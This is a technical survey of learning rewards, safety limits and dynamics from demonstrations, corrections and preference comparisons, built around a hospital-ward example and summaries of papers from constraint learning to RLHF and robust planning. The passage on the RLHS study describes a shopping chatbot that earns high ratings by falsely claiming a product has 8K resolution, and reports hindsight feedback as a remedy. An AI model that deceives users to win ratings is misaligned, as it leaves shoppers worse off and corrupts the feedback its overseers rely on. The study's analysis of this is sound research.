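On a 5-by-5 grid, the program's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. If each cell is either right or wrong, that is less than one wrong cell out of 25, compared with about six and nine. Separating the experts by preference seems to contribute little to this result. When Shah and colleagues made the program treat everyone as having the same preferences, the average error over 50 datasets was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, a difference much smaller than the variation between datasets. The larger gain may come from learning preferences from the data, since one of the older methods takes the reward as given. The program also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that no expert had happened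 to cross.

### When the dynamics are uncertain too

An option that looks better than the expert's choice is evidence of a safety limit only if the expert could really have taken it. If the analyst thinks a₂ works 90 per cent of the time but it actually works 60 per cent of the time, the clinician's refusal to use it looks like evidence of a rule that does not exist.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, accept this risk to learn limits in systems with unknown dynamics without anyone breaking them. Their program receives only safe demonstrations and the reward. It fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the results. If the predicted reward, including the estimated value of the final state, is higher than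 the expert's, the program treats the altered route as unsafe. It then trains a neural network to distinguish these routes from the demonstrations.

The method's proof shows that at least one step of a higher-reward route must be forbidden, as in the porter's ward. The training, however, raises the network's average danger score over the whole route. In the ward, this would make D and F look equally suspicious. Zhang and colleagues defend the shortcut by reporting that a large share of the states on the selected routes were forbidden.

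Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated mazes, comparing the predicted forbidden area with the true one. The overlap (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover) averaged 0.707. Two rival methods scored 0.425 and 0.379, even though they also received data that could include violations. For every method, the researchers marked the most suspicious 15 per cent of the map as forbidden, so the test shows how well each method locates the forbidden area but not how well it estimates the area's size.

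They then used the learned limits to train simulated robots on five harder tasks. The robots broke the true limits 35 to 97 per cent less often than with the main rival method. On a task with a four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps per thousand. Their method also used a fifth as much data. Much of its success presumably depends on keeping the altered routes close to the demonstrations, where the fitted dynamics are most accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the dynamics further away are a limitation.

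Even with perfect data, the limit that an analyst recovers may depend on the dynamics. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) report a theorem by Qadri and colleagues about what an ideal learner would recover, given an expert with suitably varied behaviour or several tasks with the same limit. The learner would recover the failure states and every other state from which failure has become unavoidable.

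A car approaching a wall at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so a careful driver is never closer than that at this speed. An analyst who watches the driver learns this limit. At the same speed, a car with brakes twice as strong could safely come as close as 5 metres, while one with brakes half as strong would need 20 metres and would crash if it relied on the learned limit. To transfer the limit to another car, the analyst has to use it to work out where the wall is, which requires knowing how the first car brakes.

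For a single system, a safety filter needs the larger set, because it must step in while there is still time to act. Yang and Sibai trained such filters, which change a controller's commands as little as possible to keep the system out of the learned set. In three of their four simulated systems, collision rates were between 0 and 1.8 per cent. The fourth and most complicated, a quadrotor, still crashed 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for a filter trained on the true safety labels. Most of those crashes therefore seem to come from errors in the learned limit. A slower version of the training reduced the crash rate to 9.3 per cent.

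### Choosing the next demonstration

Most demonstrations reveal little about a limit because the expert never comes near it. But an expert who takes the shortest route around an obstacle touches its edge at a few points, and those points show where the edge is and which way it faces.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose tasks to make the demonstrator's path touch the edge of the unknown limit where that is most useful. They represent the limit with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. Their program draws several plausible limits from it and finds the most uncertain point on the edge of each. It then picks a start and a goal, both probably safe, such that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the edge near that point. The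 demonstrator carries out the task, and the program updates its estimate.

In a simulation with a quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the resulting model correctly classified 99.2 per cent of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2 per cent when the program chose starts and goals at random, so it made about a seventh as many errors. With a simpler vehicle and three other obstacles, random starts and goals already gave between 94.9 and 99.1 per cent accuracy, and deliberately chosen ones raised this to at least 99.6 per cent. Most of the errors in the random version were near the obstacles' edges, where a planner designed to find short routes is likely to send the vehicle.

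The simulated demonstrators were optimisers that always took the best local route. A person would be less exact, which matters because the method infers the position of the edge from the precise shape of the path. The method also needs an expert who will perform tasks on request. A porter can easily run an extra errand, but nobody can assign a clinician a patient with a chosen condition.

### Corrections as cuts

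A person who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to see when a robot is about to do something unsafe. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, let people nudge a moving robot and use only the direction of the nudge, such as "left", to learn the limit they have in mind. (Other researchers use corrections to learn about rewards.)

Suppose a robot must keep at least d metres from a patient's bed, and d is between 0 and 2. The robot first assumes d = 1. Keeping further from the bed takes longer, so the robot balances the extra time against the risk and adds a margin of 0.2 metres, passing at 1.2 metres. The user pushes it away from the bed. If d were below 1, the robot would already be keeping more than the ideal margin and the user would have no reason to push, so d must be at least 1. Xie and colleagues also assume that people step in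 before the robot crosses the limit, so d is less than 1.2.

The robot now tries d = 1.1 metres, the midpoint of the remaining range, and passes at 1.3 metres. This time the user pushes it towards the bed, so d is at most 1.1 metres. Two nudges have narrowed the range from two metres to ten centimetres.

Real limits usually depend on several quantities. Xie and colleagues describe a limit as a weighted sum of known features, such as position and speed, with unknown weights. Each correction gives two linear inequalities in the weights that together cut away part of the set of remaining candidates. The cut always passes through the weights the robot is currently using, so these should be near the middle of the set. To find such weights, the program takes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. With r unknown weights, each correction then removes at least 1/r of the remaining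 volume. For two weights that is at least half, so ten corrections leave less than a thousandth of the original set.

In simulations of a pendulum with a limit on its angle and speed, the program needed 11.8 corrections on average to estimate the two weights accurately. A method that also tried to match the exact size of each correction needed about 240. The simulated user knew the true limit and always pushed in a direction that satisfied the method's assumption. Xie and colleagues also ran studies with people, including one in which a robot arm poured water, and report that tens of corrections were enough.

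These cuts are hard constraints, so a single mistaken correction can permanently remove the true limit. Suppose d is really 1.5 metres, but the user reacts late and pushes the robot away when it is only 1.2 metres from the bed. The program then rules out every value of d from 1.2 up, including the true one. Xie and colleagues assume only that corrections point the right way on average, but the program makes a cut after each one.

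They do provide a check for one kind of error, which occurs when the true weights lie outside the set the program started with. The program's estimates then drift towards the edge of that set. In a pendulum test with a starting set that was too small, the program stopped after seven corrections and reported the problem. The late push at the bedside would not necessarily trigger this warning. The true value of 1.5 was inside the original range of 0 to 2, and after the bad cut the estimates would settle near 1.2, well away from either end.

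## Preference comparisons: what they exclude and what they cannot

The late push at the bedside ruled out the true limit because the user had to react in time. In a preference comparison, people look at two outcomes or courses of action and say which is better, without that time pressure.

Suppose the analyst again wants to know c, the cost that the clinician attaches to the injection that comes with a₁. As before, a stable morning is worth R, or 0.9R after discounting. The analyst describes two patients. One had the injection and was stable in the morning, a result worth 0.9R − c. The other had no injection and was not stable, a result worth 0. If the clinician prefers the first result and makes no mistake, then

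c ≤ 0.9R

This bound is looser than c ≤ 0.27R, the bound from watching the clinician choose a₁. But the tighter bound assumes that a₁ succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a₂ 40 per cent. If a₂ succeeds only 10 per cent of the time and the clinician knows it, the choice of a₁ implies only that c ≤ 0.54R, and the tighter bound may exclude the true cost. The comparison does not depend on success rates, because the clinician already knows how both patients fared.

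Further comparisons can narrow the range. Suppose some patients need several injections in one evening. If R is 10 and c is really 2, the clinician would accept four injections for a stable morning (9 − 8 = 1) but not five (9 − 10 = −1). The first answer implies that c is below 2.25, and the second that it is above 1.8.

For the same reason, the answers contain no information about how often the treatments work. The clinician would prefer an injection and a recovery to no injection and no recovery, whether a₁ helps 1% of patients or 99%. The answers can bound only the reward, however many fully described results the analyst presents.

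### Questions that require a prediction

The analyst could instead ask whether it is better to *give* such patients a₁ or a₂. The clinician then has to predict the results. If neither treatment has a cost and p₁ is 0.7, the answer "a₁" implies that p₂ is at most 0.7, the same bound that prescribing a₁ gave. Lazzati and Metelli list the inequalities for both kinds of question. The inequality for two trajectories (complete records of states and actions) contains only their total rewards, while the one for two policies also contains the transition probabilities. They assume that the analyst knows those probabilities and wants to find the reward, but if the reward is known instead, the policy inequality bounds the probabilities.

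A question can also cover treatments the clinician never uses. If 30 per cent of untreated patients are stable by morning and the clinician says that a₂ is better than nothing, then p₂ is at least 0.3. Watching an optimal clinician give a₁ could never show this, because the choice does not rank the options the clinician passed over. But the answer describes only what the clinician believes, and a clinician who has never used a₂ may have little basis for that belief.

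When people compare two cases, it isn't always clear whether they are judging the decisions or the results. Suppose one patient received a₂ and was stable, and another received a₁ and was not. With R = 10 and c = 2, the first result is worth 9 and the second −2. But a₁ was the better decision, worth 4.3 on average compared with 3.6 for a₂. A clinician who judges decisions will therefore prefer the second case. An analyst who mistakes this for a judgement of results will conclude that −c ≥ 0.9R, which would make the injection itself a benefit worth at least 9.

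Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied this distinction. Most earlier work had assumed that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in the stretch of behaviour they see. Knox and colleagues propose *regret*, the total amount by which the actions fall short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

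Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return, but it still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet. Similarly, a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit has a higher return so far than a car that escapes a crash with a scrape, but it also has higher regret.

Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to better policies. The grid world was deterministic, so the result shows that people consider where a stretch of behaviour leads, but it doesn't show whether they allow for luck. Partial return remains attractive because learning a reward with it is simpler, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out.

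But regret can lead an analyst to infer the wrong reward when a person misunderstands the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person prefers to see it step off the left edge, believing that it will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. In fact the left edge is a dead end. An analyst who knows this and uses the regret model will infer that the person sees a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch by its rewards plus the value the person expects from its final state. They prove that, if people's preferences are consistent in certain ways, this model recovers the right reward even when their expectations are wrong.

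In the ward example, such an expectation is a belief about the dynamics. Suppose the description of the two-stage version of a₂ stops when the patient reaches the intermediate condition. If the patient then has probability y of being stable the following morning, this unfinished case is worth 8.1y. A clinician who prefers one injection and a stable morning, worth 7, must believe that y is at most 0.86.

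### Noisy answers and language models

People asked the same question several times do not always give the same answer. The usual way to allow for this is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(a person prefers 1 to 2) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two options. The equation is the Boltzmann formula with two choices and β = 1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it by assuming that people perceive each option's reward with a random error.

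Under this model, a clinician accepts four injections for a stable morning only 73 per cent of the time, because the advantage is 1. An analyst who treats a single answer as a hard constraint has a 27 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that c is at least 2.25. However, the frequency of the answers is informative, as it was with Boltzmann-rational choices. If 73 answers in 100 favour the injections, the advantage is ln(73/27), or about 1, so c is about 2.

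*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the same model to train language models. Developers usually start by training the language model to imitate demonstrations of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, which scores each answer, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the version it started with. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons.

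RLHF does not have to learn the dynamics of writing, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. It is much harder to predict what a reader will do with the answer and what will happen next.

Combining several people's preferences can produce a cycle even if each person is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three answers. One person ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As hard constraints, these majorities allow only rewards that score all three answers equally. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce the cycle either. Some researchers therefore model the preferences directly and look for a policy that no rival beats on average. Zeng and colleagues report that on a summarisation task, one such method won 59.8 per cent of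 comparisons against an RLHF-trained version of the same model.

### Four kinds of feedback as inequalities

In 2020, Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed treating many kinds of feedback as noisy choices, an approach they call *reward-rational choice*. Someone who switches off a robot, for instance, chooses to have it stay where it is rather than carry on. The analyst lists the options the person had, decides what course of events each one stands for, and applies the Boltzmann formula. When β is very large, each choice becomes a hard constraint.

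Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this approach to compare four kinds of feedback. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. If Φ is the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory, every piece of feedback gives one or more inequalities of the form

w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0

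In the ward example, the features are stable mornings and injections, with weights R and −c. The table shows an example of each kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The clinician gives a₁ when a₂ is available | c ≤ 0.27R |
| Comparison | The clinician prefers one injection and a stable morning to no injection and no recovery | c ≤ 0.9R |
| Correction | A machine plans no injections, which would leave the patient unstable; the clinician changes the plan to three injections and a stable morning | c ≤ 0.3R |
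| Emergency stop | A machine is about to inject a patient who will be stable anyway; the clinician stops it | c ≥ 0 |

A person who corrects or stops a machine has to predict what it would otherwise have done and what would have happened as a result. In a world with chance events, the last two inequalities would therefore also depend on the dynamics, or at least on the person's beliefs about them.

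Larian and colleagues first tested each kind of feedback with five queries on a small grid with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations ruled out more because each one contains many choices. A comparison gives one inequality, while a five-step route with four possible moves at each step gives 15, because each chosen move must be at least as good as the three alternatives.

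With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations show that the best route beats the others from the same starting point, but they don't rank two bad routes. Comparisons can rank any two routes, even from different starting points. Corrections can only rank routes with the same start, and an emergency stop can only compare a route with an interrupted version of itself. In the ward, further demonstrations of a₁ leave the bound at 0.27R, while comparisons that vary the numbers of injections and stable mornings can narrow the range of c to any precision the analyst wants.

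Larian and colleagues prove that, in the limit, comparisons exclude more than the other kinds of feedback. They show that every inequality from the other kinds is also the answer to some comparison, so comparisons exclude at least as much. To show that comparisons exclude strictly more, they assume that at least one comparison adds something the other feedback does not already imply.

The reversal may appear only after a lot of feedback. Larian and colleagues also measured the remaining set for budgets from one to 20 queries, with 100 random samples at each. Comparisons did nearly as well as demonstrations once the budget reached about 15 queries, but demonstrations left the smallest set at every budget.

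The proof also treats a demonstration as one trajectory that beats others, which suits a world without chance. In the original ward, where a patient receives at most one injection, only four results are possible: either treatment, with or without a stable morning. Ranking all four shows only that c is between 0 and 0.9R. A single demonstration by an optimal clinician lowers the upper limit to 0.27R, because the demonstration involves a gamble and the comparisons don't. Even unlimited comparisons of results cannot show which treatment this clinician should give. Similarly, Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, noise-free comparisons of partial return are not guaranteed to identify a reward with the right optimal policies.

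### Why one environment may not be enough

Some ambiguity remains however much feedback people give. Suppose every treatment in a ward involves exactly one injection. The reward for each treatment then includes the same penalty c for the injection, which cancels from every comparison, demonstration and correction. The analyst can learn that the clinician likes stable mornings but cannot learn c. If the hospital later introduces a treatment without an injection, the learned reward may recommend the wrong treatment.

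Larian and colleagues proved this for any environment whose possible trajectories are all the same in some respect that matters in other environments. They also examined 200 random layouts of a six-square grid. Some layouts narrowed the reward to a thin wedge and others left a large region, even though the feedback always included every optimal demonstration. When a layout leaves a large region, more data from it would not help, so an analyst needs a different environment.

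Their program, HSCOT, chooses both the environments and the feedback. It first lists every inequality that any feedback in the training environments could provide. It then picks the environment that offers the most inequalities, and keeps adding whichever environment offers the most new inequalities until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Within these environments, it picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

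Larian and colleagues tested the program on two sets of 50 environments, holding out 10 from each for the final test. One set contained 6-by-6 grids and the other contained mazes with lava, where the reward depended on the distance to the goal, contact with lava, closeness to lava and the number of steps. A rival method received the same amount of feedback, chosen at random. The table shows the average number of environments each method used over ten runs.

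| | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids: HSCOT | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Grids: random choice | 5.2 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Lava mazes: HSCOT | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 12.0 |
| Lava mazes: random choice | 7.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 15.0 |

Rewards learned with HSCOT led to optimal behaviour on the held-out grids with all four kinds of feedback, and the loss on the held-out mazes was close to zero. Random feedback led to worse behaviour in every case. HSCOT also covered every inequality on its list, but it always runs until it has done so, so the held-out results are better evidence that well-chosen feedback carries over to new environments.

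The lava mazes show that the ranking of feedback types also depends on which questions the analyst asks. When the questions were chosen at random, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. Entering the lava is what matters most in these mazes, and people stop an agent just before it does so, whereas two randomly chosen routes rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

These experiments are highly idealised. No people took part, every answer was correct and the environments were deterministic. HSCOT is also given the true reward in advance. The results therefore show how little feedback could be enough if someone chose it perfectly. An analyst trying to find the reward would have to choose questions without knowing it.

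### Skill and judgement

A person must be able to do a task to demonstrate it, but can compare two results just by recognising the better one. For example, patients cannot prescribe for themselves, but they can say whether a stable morning would be worth four injections. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations for language models usually cost more to collect than comparisons.

This advantage shrinks when the comparison requires a prediction. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely where they have little expertise. Demonstrators may slip or plan badly, as earlier examples showed, and people making comparisons may be fooled by a result that only looks good.

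Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. If people rate the advice before they buy, a chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, and training on such ratings rewards the false claim.

Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the purchase and its result before collecting the feedback, so that the evaluator could judge what happened instead of predicting it. They trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after the simulation, and 200 people tried them. The researchers scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it had the feature, depending on the price. Buying nothing scored 0.

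| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they learned the result, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one made shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that people cannot always tell good advice from bad when they receive it. The training feedback came from a language model used in place of human judges, so the experiment does not show how often human judges would have rewarded the false claims.

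Hindsight removes the errors in people's predictions by removing the predictions themselves. An analyst who wants to learn about the dynamics therefore loses any information about what people expect the treatments, or the televisions, to do.

### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

RLHF uses demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, so training on the comparisons can erase what the model learned from the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses both throughout. Its method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as better than everything the agent has done so far, and a deliberately bad one as worse. It then fits one reward to these orderings, any ranking of the demonstrations, and ordinary comparisons.

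Brown and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: running on two legs, walking near a cliff, landing a spacecraft and controlling a four-legged robot. The table shows the average final reward over 16 runs. The versions that combined comparisons and demonstrations received half as many of each as the versions that used only one. The last row shows the best result from learning a reward from demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons.

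| | Running | Cliff | Landing | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| One after the other | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

Using both kinds of feedback together worked far better than using them one after the other, though part of the gain may come from the rankings, which the rival method could not use. The evidence that mixing feedback helps at all is weaker, because demonstrations alone did better on two of the four tasks and most of the differences between them and the mixture could be noise. Adding bad demonstrations helped on the cliff task, where good and bad demonstrations without comparisons scored 883, but hurt on the other three tasks. All the feedback came from programs that knew the true reward, so the demonstrations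 were probably better than most people could give.

Zeng and colleagues describe a similar method for language models. It treats each demonstration as preferable to an answer that the model wrote itself, and trains one reward model on both these pairs and the ordinary comparisons. RewardBench tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. This reward model did so 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for one trained on comparisons alone. Nearly all the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2 to 76.8 per cent, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell slightly. The experiment used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so the result may not carry over to current models or to human judgements.

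Demonstrations can also improve a language model without any human comparisons. In another experiment with Mistral-7B, Zeng and colleagues repeatedly learned a reward from demonstrations and trained the model on it. The model had already been trained to imitate the same demonstrations, but two rounds of this process raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations marked out of ten, from 5.4 to 6.6. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal also learn a reward from demonstrations alone in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), using a few readable features of each answer. They report improvements whether or not the model was first trained to imitate.

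These methods combine the two kinds of feedback to learn a reward. In the ward, the combination can also help bound the dynamics. When both c and p₂ were unknown, the choice of a₁ could mean either that a₂ works badly or that the clinician likes a₁ for some other reason. Comparisons of known results can distinguish these explanations. With R = 10, the answers about four and five injections put c between 1.8 and 2.25, so a₁ has a cost and no hidden benefit. The choice of a₁ then implies that 9p₂ ≤ 6.3 − c, so p₂ is at most 0.5.

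The comparisons must reflect the prescribing clinician's goal. If the analyst asks patients instead, and they mind injections twice as much as the clinician does, c appears to be 4 and the limit on p₂ falls to about 0.26. If a₂ actually works 40 per cent of the time, that limit would exclude the true value.

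## Acting on what the choices leave open

In the ward, a₁ works 70 per cent of the time, and an optimal clinician's refusal of a₂ implies that p₂, the success rate of a₂, is between 0 and 0.7. If the goal stays the same, the hospital can choose a₁, because it is at least as good as a₂ in every remaining model. But suppose some new patients tolerate a₁ badly, so the hospital subtracts k from its value for them. If the success rates are the same for these patients, a₁ is worth 6.3 − k and a₂ is still worth 9p₂, so a₂ is better whenever p₂ is above 0.7 − k/9.

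The bound settles the decision if k is zero or negative, because a₁ is then at least as good as a₂ whatever p₂ is. It also does so if k is above 6.3, because a₁ then does more harm than good and even a useless a₂ is better. For values of k in between, the better choice depends on p₂. With k = 3, for instance, a₁ is worth 3.3 and a₂ could be worth anything from 0 to 6.3.

A new goal can also reopen the question of whether a₁ is better than a₂, even without any added cost to a₁. Suppose the hospital decides a fever is not so bad and gives it a reward of 4, while a fast pulse still earns 0. If half of a₁'s failures are fevers, a₁ is worth 6.84. If a₂ works 70 per cent of the time and all its failures are fevers, it is worth 7.38. The clinician's old choices contain no information about how a₂ fails, so they cannot rule out this possibility.

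### Four ways to decide

One approach is to pick a single model from the feasible set and plan as if it were true. This is risky because two of the methods described earlier favor different treatments at k = 3. Fitting a₂'s success rate as closely as possible to the smoothed counts gives 0.5, which makes a₂ better, while maximum causal entropy gives 0, which makes a₁ better. Both models fit the record, but neither estimate is based on any data about a₂.

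Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, prove that the loss from acting on one fitted model can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a depot has 20 parcels to deliver. A fast van delivers 20 an hour and a slow van one an hour, and both cost the same per hour. Nearly all planners use the fast van for an hour, but a few badly misjudge the costs and use the slow van for 20 hours. Both choices are optimal only if the fast van costs 20 times as much per hour, so with enough records the fitted model has that cost ratio. Under that model, every way of splitting the parcels costs the same, and a program that breaks ties at random uses 10.5 hours of van time on average instead of one. Planning for the worst costs in a range around the fitted ones avoids this by giving nearly all the parcels to the fast van.

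Another approach is to average over a probability distribution. If every p₂ from 0 to 0.7 is equally likely, a₂ is worth 3.15 on average, slightly less than a₁ at k = 3. Benac and colleagues instead find the best policy for each of 5,000 sampled models and average the policies. This amounts to a vote, which doesn't account for how much better one action is than the other. If p₂ is 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.7 with probability 0.4, a₁ is better in most models, but a₂ is worth more on average, at 4.14.

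Averages also depend on the prior, especially for treatments without data. With the smoothing constant of 0.001 that Benac and colleagues use, nearly every random draw of p₂ is close to 0 or 1. The clinician's refusal removes the draws near 1, so the average falls to about 0.001. An analyst who considered this prior neutral would in effect be assuming that a₂ never works.

A more cautious analyst plans for the worst model in the set. One way is to choose the treatment with the highest worst-case value. At k = 3 that is a₁, because a₂ might be worth nothing. This rule makes no use of the clinician's refusal of a₂, since a₂ might have been worth nothing before the refusal too. Another way is to minimise the worst-case loss, meaning the shortfall from whichever treatment is better. At k = 3, choosing a₁ loses up to 3 (if p₂ is 0.7) and choosing a₂ loses up to 3.3 (if p₂ is 0), so the analyst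 chooses a₁. Without the refusal, p₂ could be 1 and a₁ could lose 5.7, so the same rule would choose a₂.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a₁ | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Pick one model, p₂ = 0.5 | a₁ | a₂ | a₂ | a₂ |
| Pick one model, p₂ = 0 | a₁ | a₁ | a₁ | a₂ |
| Average, every p₂ equally likely | a₁ | a₁ | a₂ | a₂ |
| Highest worst-case value | a₁ | a₁ | a₁ | a₂ |
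| Smallest worst-case loss | a₁ | a₁ | a₂ | a₂ |
| Size of that loss | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 0 |

Averaging and minimising the worst-case loss give the same results throughout the table only because the average of a uniform distribution is the midpoint of its range. With most other priors, the results would sometimes differ.

The last row helps with the remaining option, holding back to ask for more feedback. At k = 1 the hospital might accept a possible loss of 1 and carry on. At k = 3 it might first ask the clinician which treatment they would give if a₁ had an extra cost of 3. If the clinician knows p₂, either answer settles the decision. Asking about an extra cost of 1 is less useful because only the answer "a₂" would settle it, by putting p₂ above 0.59, while "a₁" would leave a possible loss of 2. (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea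 to unknown rewards, choosing the dynamics under which to query the expert.) If the clinician has never used a₂, a small trial would be better evidence than their opinion.

### The loss that feedback cannot remove

Lazzati and Metelli put the worst-case approach into a general form, with the reward as the unknown. An *application* is whatever the analyst wants to do with the reward, such as planning in a new environment or measuring how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It consists of the available options x and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if the true reward is r. The analyst chooses the x with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set F:

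I = minₓ max L(r, x), with the maximum over all r in F

Lazzati and Metelli call I the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application. It depends on both the feedback and the application. In the ward, where the dynamics are the unknown, the same refusal has an uninformativeness of 0 at k = 7 and 3 at k = 3. If the hospital can randomize treatment, giving a₂ to 48 per cent of patients lowers the uninformativeness at k = 3 to about 1.6 per patient and also produces the first records of what a₂ does.

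Skalse and colleagues had earlier proposed a stricter test, under which feedback is good enough only if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli object that this treats tiny disagreements as failures. Suppose one reward gives 1 for the left action and 0 for the right, while another gives 0.9 and 1. The best action differs, but always going left loses at most 0.1. (They suggest that choosing each half the time would be better still. In fact that loses 0.5 under the first reward, and the best mixture goes right only one time in eleven.)

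The gain over picking an arbitrary reward can be very large. When the application is the expert's own task, an analyst who follows an optimal expert loses nothing, but one who picks the zero reward, which also fits the expert's choices, may end up with the worst policy.

To illustrate the method, Lazzati and Metelli simulated a three-lane road on which a traveller, Alice, passes balls, squares and triangles. She values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the program is not given these values. It has to estimate how much more she would get from always steering right than from always steering left, and the true difference is 0.39. The program was given one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Among the rewards that fit all six, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The program outputs the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Using an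 arbitrary reward from the set could have given an error as large as 1.64.

The actual error was only 0.19, but the range is more informative than the estimate. The range includes zero, so six pieces of correct feedback did not even establish which policy Alice prefers, and an analyst who reported only "0.2" would hide this.

### Why the safest answer can lie outside the set

The reward with the smallest worst-case loss may be one that the feedback has ruled out. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two remaining rewards:

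| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The other possible reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Planning with one reward leads to action 1 and planning with the other leads to action 2. Either plan loses 1 if the other reward is true, while action 3 never loses more than 0.5. A planner will choose action 3 only if the analyst supplies a reward that ranks it first, and neither candidate does. Adding every weighted average of the two rewards to the set does not help, because equal weights score all three actions the same and any other weights favour action 1 or action 2.

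The same thing can happen when the aim is to estimate the rewards themselves. Suppose three unknown rewards each lie between −1 and 1 and add up to at least 1. Each of them could be as low as −1 or as high as 1, so the only guess that is never wrong by more than 1 on any of them is 0, 0, 0. That guess adds up to 0, so it cannot be the true set of rewards. A compromise between several possible descriptions of the expert can still be a good basis for action, even if it is not a possible description itself.

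### Planning over a set of dynamics

The worst model is easy to find in the ward because only p₂ is unknown. With many states, the problem becomes a *robust Markov decision process*, in which the planner knows only that the dynamics lie in some set and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case total reward. It is as if an adversary saw the policy and then picked the dynamics in the set that give it the lowest total reward.

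Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that this is manageable when the set is *rectangular*, which means that the adversary's choice in one state never restricts the choices available in another. In the simplest case the adversary also chooses separately for each action, and the worst-case values satisfy

V(s) = maxₐ min_T [R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

A computer can start with any guess at V and apply this formula repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below a thousandth of its original size after 66 passes. Each pass needs only a small separate search in each state.

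Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that an efficient method could also quickly determine whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

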